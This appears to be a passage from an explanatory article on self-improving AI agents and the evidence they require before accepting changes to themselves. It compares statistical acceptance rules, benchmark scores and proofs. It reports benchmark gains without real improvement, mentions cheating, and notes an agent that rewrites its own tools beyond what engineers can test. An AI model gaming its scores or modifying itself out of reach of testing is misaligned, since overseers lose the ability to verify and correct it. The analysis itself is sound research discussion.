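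Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other rules on three benchmarks and two language models. When a rule accepted every change that raised the score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The other rules included two versions of Wu and colleagues' method, one of which never accepted a change, while the other accepted only three in all its runs.

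The average improvement in the final score differed much less, at 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the rule that accepted every higher score. That rule finished ahead in two of the six settings but had larger setbacks along the way. The formal guarantee is weaker than the results, since it allows 30% of the accepted changes to be bad. It also depends on an assumed limit on the bias from reusing test questions, and Gao and colleagues cannot determine the exact limit from data.

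Other successors change how programs search for improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high coding score as a sign that an agent will also be good at improving itself, but Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found a mismatch between the two in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets a program also rewrite the procedure that generates its future changes. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so engineers cannot test the final version beforehand.

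Scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system that solved 78.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench sample and 93.3% of Polyglot. That system used a newer language model, so the self-rewriting may not explain the whole increase. The same paper describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

### What each kind of evidence excludes

The table compares the evidence that these systems require before they accept or favour a change.

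| Evidence | What it excludes if its assumptions hold | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of higher expected utility | Every change that lowers expected utility | Harm that the utility function ignores or counts too lightly |
| Statistical bound with a 5% budget | Every change that fails to raise the average score, except for a 5% chance of one or more mistakes | Rare but severe failures, and harm that the score does not measure |
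| Higher benchmark score | Changes that do worse on the tested tasks | Lucky scores, cheating and failures on other tasks |

Suppose a change makes the valve neuron more accurate on 999 readings in 1,000 but damages the valve on the other. A benchmark of 200 random readings has an 82% chance of missing the damage. A larger statistical test would probably include the damaging reading, but would still accept the change if the average score rose. Even a Gödel machine could accept the change if the designer had set too small a penalty for a broken valve. Requiring a proof that the output never exceeds 1 would rule out the change.
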